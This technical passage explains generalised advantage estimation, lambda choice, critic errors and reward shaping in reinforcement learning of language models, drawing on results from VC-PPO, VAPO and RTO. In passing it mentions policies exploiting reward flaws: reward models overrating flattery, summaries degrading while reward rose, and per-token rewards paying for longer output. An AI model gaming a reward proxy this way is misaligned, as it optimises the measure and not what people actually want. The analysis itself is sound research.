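With an exact critic, the prediction at any prefix is the average of the possible predictions one token later. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this property to train reward models whose scores for unfinished responses are meaningful. It also means that the residuals are uncorrelated. Whatever happened earlier, the next residual averages zero, so the product of an earlier and a later residual averages zero too. The variance of the estimate is then a plain sum:

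$$\text{Var}(\hat{A}_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{l \ge 0}\lambda^{2l}\,\text{Var}(\delta_{t+l} \mid s_t).$$

The term for $l=0$ is the variation in the token's own advantage, which is the signal. The rest is noise from later choices.

When $\lambda = 1$, the residuals add up to $R - V(s_t)$, so their total variance is the variance of the final score. If the score comes from a check that returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. For a given $p$, a longer response spreads the same variance over more tokens.

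If a 1,000-token response starts with a 50% chance of passing and each token resolves an equal share of the uncertainty, each residual has a variance of 0.00025, or a standard deviation of 0.016. In the advantage estimate for a token near the start, the noise from later tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5 at lambda 1, about 32 times that of the token's own residual. At lambda 0.95, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.048, or three times that of the residual. At lambda 0, later tokens add no noise.

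A real critic adds noise of its own. At lambda 1 the variance of the advantage is

$$\text{Var}(R - V) = \text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(V) - 2\,\text{Cov}(R,V),$$

which *Terminal-RSI* points out depends on how well the predictions track the outcomes as well as on how much they vary. Suppose passes and failures are equally common, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 but no relation to the outcome. The variance rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The gradient is still unbiased, but a constant baseline would have been better.

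Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, measure this with explained variance, $1 - \text{Var}(R-V)/\text{Var}(R)$. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a constant prediction, and $-0.36$ for the useless critic above. Even an exact critic scores below 1 while the outcome is still uncertain.

Their experiments also suggest that the remaining noise is worth reducing. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checks, they compared lambda 1 with 0.999888 in responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. The lower value gave significantly higher rewards, although they ran only two seeds per setting. They chose 0.999888 because, compounded over 8,192 tokens, it leaves the score with 40% of its weight. If the critic were exact and the uncertainty resolved evenly, the variance formula implies a cut of about 54% in the variance for the first token of a response that long.

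### Why robots have a different problem

A walking robot's return has no comparable limit, because rewards accumulate. In the 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues gave a two-legged robot a constant 0.2 per time step, partly to stop it from learning to end episodes early, and let episodes run for up to 2,000 steps. Suppose half the episodes end in a fall after 200 steps and the rest run to the limit. The constant alone then adds 40 to the return of the short episodes and 400 to that of the long ones, which gives a standard deviation of 180. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score is at most 0.5, however long the episode.

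A reward model's score has no fixed upper limit, but each response gets only one, so the score's variance need not grow with response length. The noise from per-token drift penalties does grow with length, because the penalties add up. If the log ratio between the policy and the reference model varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, a penalty weight of 0.05 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 over 50 tokens and 0.79 over 1,000. An RLHF run with long responses and a penalty inside the reward is therefore a little more like robotics than a run with only a terminal reward.

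### Why the gradient can still get noisier with length

A limit on the noise in each advantage doesn't limit the noise in the whole gradient. At lambda 1 with a constant baseline $b$, one response contributes

$$(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is again the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. A single noisy number multiplies every token's term. If the answer passes by luck, training makes all 1,000 of its tokens more likely, including those that did nothing for the result.

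The growth is easy to calculate for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and a baseline of 0.5. The factor $(R-b)^2$ is then always 0.25. Keane and Gao prove that the directions $g_t$ for different steps are uncorrelated, so the average squared size of the contribution is

$$0.25\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|^2.$$

Each additional token adds to this sum. If the directions have similar sizes, the gradient estimate from a response four times as long has about twice the standard deviation, though the true gradient may be no larger.

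An exact critic could prevent this growth. The table gives the approximate variance of one response's gradient, in units of the average squared size of a single $g_t$. It assumes a 50% pass rate and uncertainty that resolves evenly, and ignores correlations between the tokens' terms.

| Weight on each token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus 0.5 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
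| Exact critic, λ = 1 | 13 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Exact critic, λ = 0.95 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Exact critic, λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At lambda 1, even an exact critic only halves the variance. Most of a critic's potential benefit comes from lowering lambda, but doing so also lets the critic's errors bias the gradient.

In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how gradient variance grows with response length, using a verifiable reward and no critic. They sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from a 7-billion-parameter model and computed each response's gradient for part of the last layer. The squared distance from the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to length. Their derivation ignores covariance between tokens. *COPC* (2026) gives the exact formula, which adds a covariance for every pair of tokens, so growth could be faster or slower than proportional.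 *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) adds that the gradient of an action's log-probability can be extremely large when the action is rarely chosen, which amplifies any noise in the advantage.

He and colleagues reduce the noise by giving long responses less weight. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, their method took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached in 1,000. They describe the weighting as unbiased, but their proof treats the length of a response as fixed in advance, when it depends on the tokens the policy picks. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the weighting reduces their influence and changes the expected gradient, so the faster training may come with some bias.

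### Noise from prompts and error from reward models

Some of the variation in scores comes from the prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%. The overall variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between the prompts and only 0.09 from differences between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's expected score removes the larger part. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this expected score the optimal baseline. The best baseline also depends on the sizes of the directions $g_t$, but Keane and Gao found that the expected return usually reduces variance about as well.

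An estimate of the expected score is uncertain if it comes from a few samples. With a 50% pass rate, the average score of seven other responses to the same prompt has a standard error of 0.19. Venkatraman and colleagues note that averaging 15 responses reduces this only to 0.13.

Even a perfect baseline leaves noise from the choice of prompts, because different prompts require different changes to the policy. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the variance of the gradient into parts due to the state, the action and later events. A baseline that depends only on the state affects the part due to the action. A lower lambda reduces the part due to later events, which was much larger than the part due to the action in one of the paper's tasks. Only a larger or more varied batch reduces the part due to the state.

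All these kinds of noise average out over enough samples, but a reward model's errors do not. If a reward model overrates flattery by 0.3 points every time, averaging over a million responses reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but leaves the bias in place. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions and with large datasets, the variance of a reward model's score differences is inversely proportional to the amount of preference data. Four times as many comparisons would therefore halve the typical error from limited data, but sampling more responses from the policy would not reduce it.

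When researchers call GAE unbiased at lambda 1, they therefore mean unbiased for the average reward-model score, which may differ from what people want. In the drifting summarisation runs that Huang and colleagues reported, the reward rose while the summaries became almost unreadable, and an unbiased gradient would have led to the same result. Automatic checks have a milder version of this problem, for example when unit tests miss a bug.

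### Spreading the reward over tokens

Rewarding individual tokens could reduce the noise caused by a single late score, but the policy may then learn to maximise something other than that score. The reward shaping described earlier avoids this risk. At $\gamma = 1$, it adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$, called the potential, is a function of the prefix. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged for episodes of limited length.

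The proof requires the potential to be zero once the response has ended, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to Grześ (2017). If the final potential were 0.3 for responses with a confident ending and 0 for others, confident endings would earn a bonus of 0.3. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extends the guarantee to text generation with an objective that also rewards randomness in the policy. This added reward is closely related to RLHF's drift penalty.

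Safe shaping has no effect on GAE if the critic is exact. The critic for the shaped task predicts $V - \Phi$, and each residual is

$$r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \big[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the same as before. Shaping can help when the critic is poor, because $\Phi$ then supplies part of the prediction that the critic has yet to learn.

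Sources differ on whether the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. This disagreement matters little in batch training. If the potential stays fixed while the program computes a batch's rewards, the added terms still telescope, and the expected gradient at lambda 1 is unchanged. But the critic has to keep relearning its targets, and if it lags behind them, it can bias the gradient at lower lambdas.

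### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, took token rewards from a second language model, in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They trained this model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to human preference pairs without a separate reward model. A token earns a positive reward if the DPO model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does:

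$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The second term is the usual drift penalty, and the last token also receives an ordinary reward model's score.

The choice of reward has a theoretical basis. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, and $V^*$ its value function, with penalties included. For text, the equations in the paper imply that

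$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $r$ is the true reward. The log ratio is thus the true reward after shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. If the DPO model were exactly $\pi^*$, its token rewards would therefore be a safe way to spread the true score. A real DPO model is only an approximation, and RTO adds its rewards to the reward model's score, so the total changes and the best policy can change with it.

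Zhong and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on the total and how much on the placement. All runs used Llama 3 8B and rewards based on preference data. The table shows percentages on two chat benchmarks where a language model judges the answers, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Where the DPO reward goes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
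| PPO | Not used | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | All on the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | On each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | On each token, then subtracted in full at the last | 27.5 | 19.2 |

DDPO, Semi-RTO and RTO distribute the same DPO reward in different ways, and results improved as the rewards became denser. RS-PPO is strictly safe shaping because the subtraction leaves only the reward model's score in the total. It did about as well as RTO, which suggests most of the gain came from earlier feedback rather than a better objective. In theory, RS-PPO has the same optimum as PPO with that reward model, so shaping probably helped because the critic was inaccurate or training stopped short of the optimum. The comparison with the PPO row is less controlled because that run used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO used a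 1-billion-parameter one.

RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues support this with a worst-case argument about searching for the best response. With two possible tokens and a length of 20, a learner that receives only total scores may have to try all 1,048,576 responses. If an ideal model gives some response a probability of at least one half, and the learner receives that model's log-probability for each token, four tries are enough. But those token rewards contain information that a total score lacks, so with this argument Zhong and colleagues show why good token rewards are valuable, but not how to get them.

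*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues that token rewards are unnecessary because scores for whole responses are enough to estimate the policy gradient without bias. This argument is compatible with using token rewards to reduce the number of samples needed, since an unbiased estimate can still require a great many.

### Dividing up the reward model's score

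In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided the reward model's score among the tokens. They used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each token contributed to a network's output by masking tokens and measuring how the output changes. They converted these contributions into positive shares that add up to 1 and gave each token its share of the score as a reward. They then used an automatic search over 25 short training trials to choose how to mix these rewards with the original terminal reward.

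The experiments used PPO on two preference datasets. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the standard terminal reward won 48.7% of comparisons against the supervised model, and all nine dense variants did better, with win rates of 51.0% to 57.6%. On UltraFeedback, the terminal reward won 57.6%, and the dense variants ranged from 51.1% to 64.8%, with five of the nine beating it. Six of the variants also had a round of tuning that the terminal reward did not. Dividing the score can help, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

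Koo and colleagues argue that their method is a form of potential-based shaping and so preserves the best policy. But such shaping requires a potential that depends only on the prefix, and their method uses the finished response to decide each token's share of the score. Suppose a response has two tokens and always scores 1. The second token's share is 0.8 if it is "indeed" and 0.2 if it is "so", and the first token receives the rest. GAE counts only rewards from the second token onwards when computing that token's advantage, so "indeed" gets an advantage 0.6 higher than "so" although both responses score the same. Keeping the total fixed therefore preserves the best policy only if the rewards for earlier tokens don't depend on later choices.

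*TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, doesn't hold the total reward fixed. GPT-4 revised rejected responses with as few edits as possible, and a second network learned from the edits to tell good tokens from bad ones. During PPO, each token received a reward between −1 and 1 based on that network's confidence. The paper reports better results than PPO with one score per response when training on human preference data. But with an average reward of 0.1 per token, a 400-token response gets 40 and a 200-token response gets 20, so the policy can increase its reward by writing more. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same effect from repeated bonuses in other tasks. Changing the optimum isn't always a mistake, since the original reward model was only a stand-in for human judgement, but a higher total reward is then no longer evidence of a better response by the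 original measure.

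## Why does the usual lambda of 0.95 fail on long responses?

When lambda is 0.95, the weight of the final score in a token's advantage falls by 5% for each token further from the end. For a token 100 tokens from the end, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. The 48-token summaries of Stiennon and colleagues were short enough to avoid the problem, since their first token still got about 9% of the score directly. In a 1,000-token answer, the first token gets about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the score, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

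A lambda of 0.95 shrinks the score's weight as fast as a gamma of 0.95 would, but it moves the lost weight to the critic's later predictions, whereas gamma would discard it. The decay from lambda is therefore harmful only where those predictions are wrong or slow to reflect what is already in the response.

Suppose a false assumption early in a long solution lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 20%, and the critic's prediction drops only 300 tokens later. The true advantage of the token that introduced the assumption is −0.4. GAE's average estimate is −0.4 at a lambda of 1 and −0.30 at 0.999. At 0.95 it is about −0.00000008, so training would leave the mistake as likely as before.

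### The collapse of PPO on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to write long chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer. The reward was verifiable and depended only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their baseline was ordinary PPO with a lambda of 0.95, no drift penalty and a critic that started from a reward model.

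Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. A checker that scores only the final answer does not favour short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages and identified two problems.

One cause was the critic's initialisation. A critic copied from a reward model scores unfinished text too low, as in the summary example from Huang and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues report that its predictions rise along the response. The TD residuals are therefore positive at successive steps, and GAE adds them up.

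The other problem was that the score's signal decayed on its way back to early prefixes. In the standard setup, the same lambda determines the critic's targets, and at 0.95 the target for an early prefix is made up almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. If the critic fitted its targets perfectly after every batch, and learned nothing about one position from another, information about the score would move back about 20 tokens per batch and take some 400 batches to reach the start of an 8,000-token response. A real network generalises between positions and can be faster, but until the information arrives, the critic keeps training on its own inaccurate predictions. Yuan and colleagues add that these targets shift whenever the critic changes, which tends to destabilise training.

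Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) addresses this failure with two changes. Before reinforcement learning starts, it trains the critic on the final scores of responses sampled from a fixed policy. During reinforcement learning, it uses a lambda of 1 for the critic's targets and a lower lambda for the policy's advantages. The stated reason is that the critic can tolerate noisy targets because it fits them by regression, whereas noise does more harm to a policy gradient. After critic pretraining, the responses no longer collapsed.

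After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted at 150 steps. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, and they interpret the slow phase as the time when the critic learns which tokens help. On that reading, a brief warm-up that only brings predictions into the right range would end before the critic learns this.

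### How low predictions shorten responses

Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against token position and found that they were more positive for earlier tokens. They conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes less. That conclusion doesn't follow from the policy gradient. At any given prefix, the policy chooses between tokens for the same position, so a bonus they all share cancels out, as a baseline does. Responses get shorter if stopping gets a larger bonus than continuing.

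When lambda is below 1, a critic that underrates unfinished text produces such a difference, as the previous section showed for a constant error. Suppose the policy would solve the problem half the time from a given prefix, so the prefix's true value is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A response that stops there has no answer and scores −1. Suppose also that the critic rates every unfinished prefix 2 points too low, and that the policy rarely stops at this point.

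| Choice at the prefix | True advantage | Average estimate, λ = 0.95 | Average estimate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without an answer | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue for another 100 tokens | About 0 | 0.01 | 2 |

At lambda 1, both estimates are 2 points too high, so continuing still rates 1 point higher than stopping. At 0.95, the later predictions are too low by the same amount as the first, so continuing seems to gain nothing, and training favours stopping even though it guarantees a wrong answer.

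A critic initialised from a reward model adds a further incentive to answer early, because it underestimates value less as the text looks more complete. A token that begins the final answer raises the critic's next few predictions, so it receives a higher advantage estimate even if the reasoning before it is incomplete.

Positive early advantages can also shorten responses more directly if the program averages the loss within each response before averaging over responses. Each token's weight then includes a factor of $1/T$, where $T$ is the response length. A shared positive bonus no longer cancels, because it gets more weight on tokens that lead to short responses. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) averaged the loss this way in the plain PPO baseline for *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance. If the earlier runs did too, the original explanation is partly right.

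### The claim that any critic will do

Errors in the value function can bias the policy gradient at any lambda below 1, as the bias formula in the previous section shows. To justify separate lambdas, Yuan and colleagues argue instead that GAE can use any value function without adding bias. They write GAE as a weighted average of $k$-step returns minus $V(s_t)$, then correctly drop $V(s_t)$ because it is a baseline. But every $k$-step return that stops before the end of the response also contains $V(s_{t+k})$, which is not a baseline because it is a prediction for a prefix that includes the token being evaluated.

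The collapse is a counterexample to the claim, since the baseline used a value function taken from a reward model and its errors pushed the policy in the wrong direction. The two lambdas still don't have to be equal, because the critic is trained to predict the same expected return whichever lambda sets its targets.

### What the VC-PPO scores measure

Yuan and colleagues compared versions of the method with a context limit of 8,000 tokens. The table gives their percentage scores on AIME, on GPQA (difficult science questions) and on Codeforces programming problems. The second AIME column counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

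| Version | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE" | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Policy lambda 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Policy lambda 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Policy lambda 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
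| Policy lambda 1.0 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The row "without Decoupled-GAE" matches the row for a policy lambda of 1.0 in every column except Codeforces, so the version without separate lambdas evidently used 1.0 for both networks, not 0.95. Its 12.5-point deficit on AIME therefore measures the benefit of a lower lambda for the policy. It doesn't measure how much targets at 0.95 harm the critic, although signal decay in the critic was the main argument for separating the lambdas. The VC-PPO row also nearly repeats the row for 0.99, so the paper's best-known result probably used 0.99, even though the description of the setup gives 0.95.

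A policy lambda of 0.95 did surprisingly well when the critic was pretrained and had full returns as its targets. It scored within 0.6 points of 0.99, a difference too small to be meaningful on a test of a few dozen problems. At either value, the first token of an 8,000-token response gets almost none of the score directly. The decay in the policy's advantages therefore did little harm in these runs once the critic was good enough to stand in for the score. The usual 0.95 seems to fail mainly because it is paired with a poor critic and helps to keep that critic poor.

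With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024, and GRPO scored 38.9% in the same setup. GRPO scored slightly higher on GPQA, with 49.4% to VC-PPO's 48.8%.

### Making lambda depend on length

*VAPO* kept both remedies and replaced the policy's fixed lambda with a rule. For a response of $l$ tokens,

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The rule sets the effective range of the estimate, $1/(1-\lambda)$, to $\alpha l$, a constant fraction of the response length $l$. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.05, the range is 5% of the length, or 400 tokens in a response of 8,000.

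The full system scored 60% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. It used the same base model as VC-PPO, without examples of long reasoning to imitate first, and an automatic check of the answers. Three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61, so the result was stable. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60 |
| Without the length rule | 45 |
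| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

Removing any of the other four components (clipping, loss averaging, imitation of correct answers and the number of responses per prompt) lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The three losses in the table add up to 91 points, but the full system beats plain PPO by only 55, so the components evidently depend on one another and the losses can't be read as shares of the improvement. Critic pretraining still stands out, because without it the model collapsed much as plain PPO did, whatever its lambda. This experiment also supplies evidence missing from VC-PPO. The 27-point loss without separate lambdas is attributed to decaying reward signals, which makes sense only if the critic's lambda dropped below 1.

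*VAPO* motivates the rule with the calculation that opened this section, but the rule doesn't repair the decay for early tokens. The first token's direct share of the score is approximately

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\Big)^{l} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which hardly depends on length. At an $\alpha$ of 0.05 it is $e^{-20}$, or two billionths.

| Response length, in tokens | λ at α = 0.05 | First token's share | λ at α = 1.5 | First token's share |
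|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | Practically 0 | 0.9933 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.95 | Practically 0 | 0.9983 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 0.9975 | Practically 0 | 0.99992 | 51% |

At 0.05, the rule gives lambdas above 0.95 for responses longer than 400 tokens and below 0.95 for shorter ones. In an 8,000-token response, it increases the number of tokens that directly receive at least 5% of the score from about 60 to about 1,200, all at the end. The advantages for the other 85% of the response still depend almost entirely on the critic, but they use its predictions from further ahead. A critic error that lasts 50 tokens passes into the advantage almost in full at 0.95, but only about 12% of it does at 0.9975. The 15 points may come from using these later predictions, from the extra credit near the end, or from the lower lambdas on short responses, and the ablation can't separate these effects.

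With an $\alpha$ of 1.5, the value used in *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026), the same formula gives a different estimator, in which half the score reaches the first token directly at any response length. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the formula gives negative lambdas for responses shorter than 20 tokens, so lambda also needs a lower limit. *Li$^{2}$SAO* keeps lambda between 0 and 1.

In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call the rule an intuitive heuristic. They ask whether its form is optimal and whether performance might be sensitive to $\alpha$. They offer no experiments, but the difference between $\alpha$ values of 0.05 and 1.5 is some reason to take the second question seriously.

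There is also a bias in the rule that a fixed lambda avoids. With an exact critic and fixed weights, later residuals average zero and leave the estimate unbiased. Under the rule, their weights depend on how long the response turns out to be, and length often goes together with success. Suppose that 100 tokens after a certain token it becomes clear whether an approach works. Half the time it does, and the response ends at 400 tokens. Otherwise the policy keeps trying and gives a wrong answer after 8,000. With scores of 1 and 0, an exact critic's prediction jumps from 0.5 to 1 or to 0. At an $\alpha$ of 0.05, GAE multiplies the upward jump by $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ and the downward one by $0.9975^{100} \approx 0.78$, so the token's average advantage gains a spurious

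$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.006 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.78 \approx -0.19.$$

This effect would penalise tokens after which failures run longer than successes, a common pattern in reasoning models. It would not penalise an equally promising token whose successes and failures are equally long. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is in practice.

### Experiments that favour lambda 1

In VC-PPO's comparison, a policy lambda of 1 performed worst of the four settings. Two other teams, also using verifiable rewards for mathematics and reasoning, found that 1 worked better than 0.95.

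In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO with gamma and lambda both set to 1. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and anything else 0, with no drift penalty. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500, slightly above a DeepSeek model trained from the same base, and took a tenth of the training steps. Training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with lambda at 1, but rose slowly and fluctuated with lambda at 0.95, where response length also became unstable. In a separate experiment with a fine-tuned Llama model, setting lambda to 1 with no drift penalty was again the most stable and gave the best final performance.

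Hu and colleagues started their critic from the base language model with a random output layer, and trained it for 12 optimisation steps per policy step. Bias inherited from a reward model therefore can't explain why a lambda of 0.95 did worse, but the critic's targets might. The main recipe defines these targets as full returns, but it is unclear whether the 0.95 run also changed them. If it did, the result is compatible with VC-PPO, where a lambda of 0.95 worked for the policy when the critic was trained with a lambda of 1.

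*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, contains a similar comparison on the MATH benchmark using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a lambda of 0.95, but came close to it with a lambda of 1. The report cites PPO's need for careful tuning, and for the memory and computation to run a second large network, as reasons to prefer GRPO.

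*DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that a critic struggles with long reasoning because the policy often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes a partial response a poor guide to the final reward. This uncertainty alone doesn't bias GAE, because an exact critic would predict the average reward over the possible endings. But a real critic has to learn this average from single outcomes, which give little information about any one prefix.

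Both comparisons show that the default of 0.95 can be a bad choice. They are only weak evidence that 1 is better than every lower value, because neither included a value between 0.95 and 1.

### The gap between 0.99 and 1

The effect of lambda depends on its distance from 1, so a list such as 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 is coarser than it looks. The table shows what several values mean for an 8,000-token response.

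| Lambda | Effective range, in tokens | First token's direct share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 45% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 100% |

With the first three settings, the training signal at the start of the response comes almost entirely from the critic. With lambda at 1, the critic is only a baseline. Any real compromise needs a lambda between 0.99 and 1, and such a list has no values in that range. The first token of this response would receive 10%, 50% and 90% of the score at lambdas of about 0.99971, 0.99991 and 0.99999.

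Venkatraman and colleagues make this criticism of several earlier studies, including VC-PPO, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DeepSeek-R1*. On Reasoning Gym, they found that 0.999888, a value none of those three had tried, beat 1 both with an ordinary critic and with one that could see the reference answer. They calculated this value for 8,192 tokens including the prompt, but responses stopped at 6,144 tokens, so the first token of even the longest response kept about half the score. At that token, the small change from 1 to 0.999888 moves about half the weight from the observed outcome to the critic's predictions.

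A coarse sweep over lambda, such as 0.95, 0.99 and 1, can mislead whether the critic is poor or good. With a poor critic, 0.95 and 0.99 both fail, and the experimenter concludes that bootstrapping is useless for text, when a value between 0.99 and 1 might have helped. If the critic is good, both values beat 1, as in VC-PPO, and the experimenter recommends the range below 1 without having tried most of it. Yuan and colleagues recommend any value from 0.95 up to but not including 1, which covers effective ranges from 20 tokens to many times the length of any response.

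The results of a lambda sweep also depend on the critic. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems, with answers checked automatically. They chose problems the model could already solve, so that any failure to approach a perfect score would point to a fault in the method. Using a variant of PPO with a different clipping rule, they found that training was stable at a lambda of 1 but unstable at 0.99. When they restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible scores, 0 to 1, the reward at 0.99 climbed towards a perfect score. Training the critic at a lambda of 1 made the reward steadier still.

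After making these and a few other repairs, they compared three settings for the policy. A lambda of 0.99, which had looked unusable in the first comparison, fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and then declined. A lambda of 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length rule with an $\alpha$ of 0.4, which gives the first token about 8% of the score, was the best compromise.

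### Batch size as an explanation

The number of responses behind each update may account for some of the remaining disagreement. A larger batch averages away noise and leaves bias as it was, so the same pair of lambdas can change places as batches grow. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this through the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one, which is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a batch of $B$ responses, its expected value is approximately

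$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, and $\nu$ measures the noise relative to the size of the average gradient. Bias lowers $c$, and more data does not raise it.

As an invented example, suppose a low lambda has a $c$ of 0.6 and a $\nu$ of 100, while a lambda of 1 has a $c$ of 1 and a $\nu$ of 2,500. With 128 responses per update, the low lambda gives the better direction, by 0.45 to 0.22. With 8,192 responses, a lambda of 1 does better, by 0.88 to 0.60. The two are equal at 1,250 responses.

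The published experiments fit this pattern where they state a batch size:

| Experiment | Policy settings compared | Best setting | Responses per policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 1 | 0.95 and 0.99 | Not stated |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.95, 1 | 1 | 8,192 in the main recipe |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.95, 1 | 1 | Not stated |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | 0.999888, 1 | 0.999888 | 128 |
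| Qi and colleagues | 0.99, 1, length rule with α = 0.4 | Length rule | 256 |

Five experiments can't establish the cause because they used different models, critics and candidate lambdas, but Wei and colleagues varied batch size and lambda together. In one set of runs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatic checks and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The critic was pretrained, learned from full returns and could see the reference solution. The policy used the length rule with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, so about 0.0045%, 14% or 51% of the score, respectively, reached the first token.

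GRPO, which has no bootstrapping bias, was the point of comparison. With batches of 4 and 16 responses, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO beat PPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 but only matched the two versions that bootstrapped less. Heavy reliance on the critic thus lost its advantage first, as the formula predicts. On simulated control tasks with up to 200 actions, where the gradients were measured directly, heavy bootstrapping also moved the average gradient further from the true direction as training went on.

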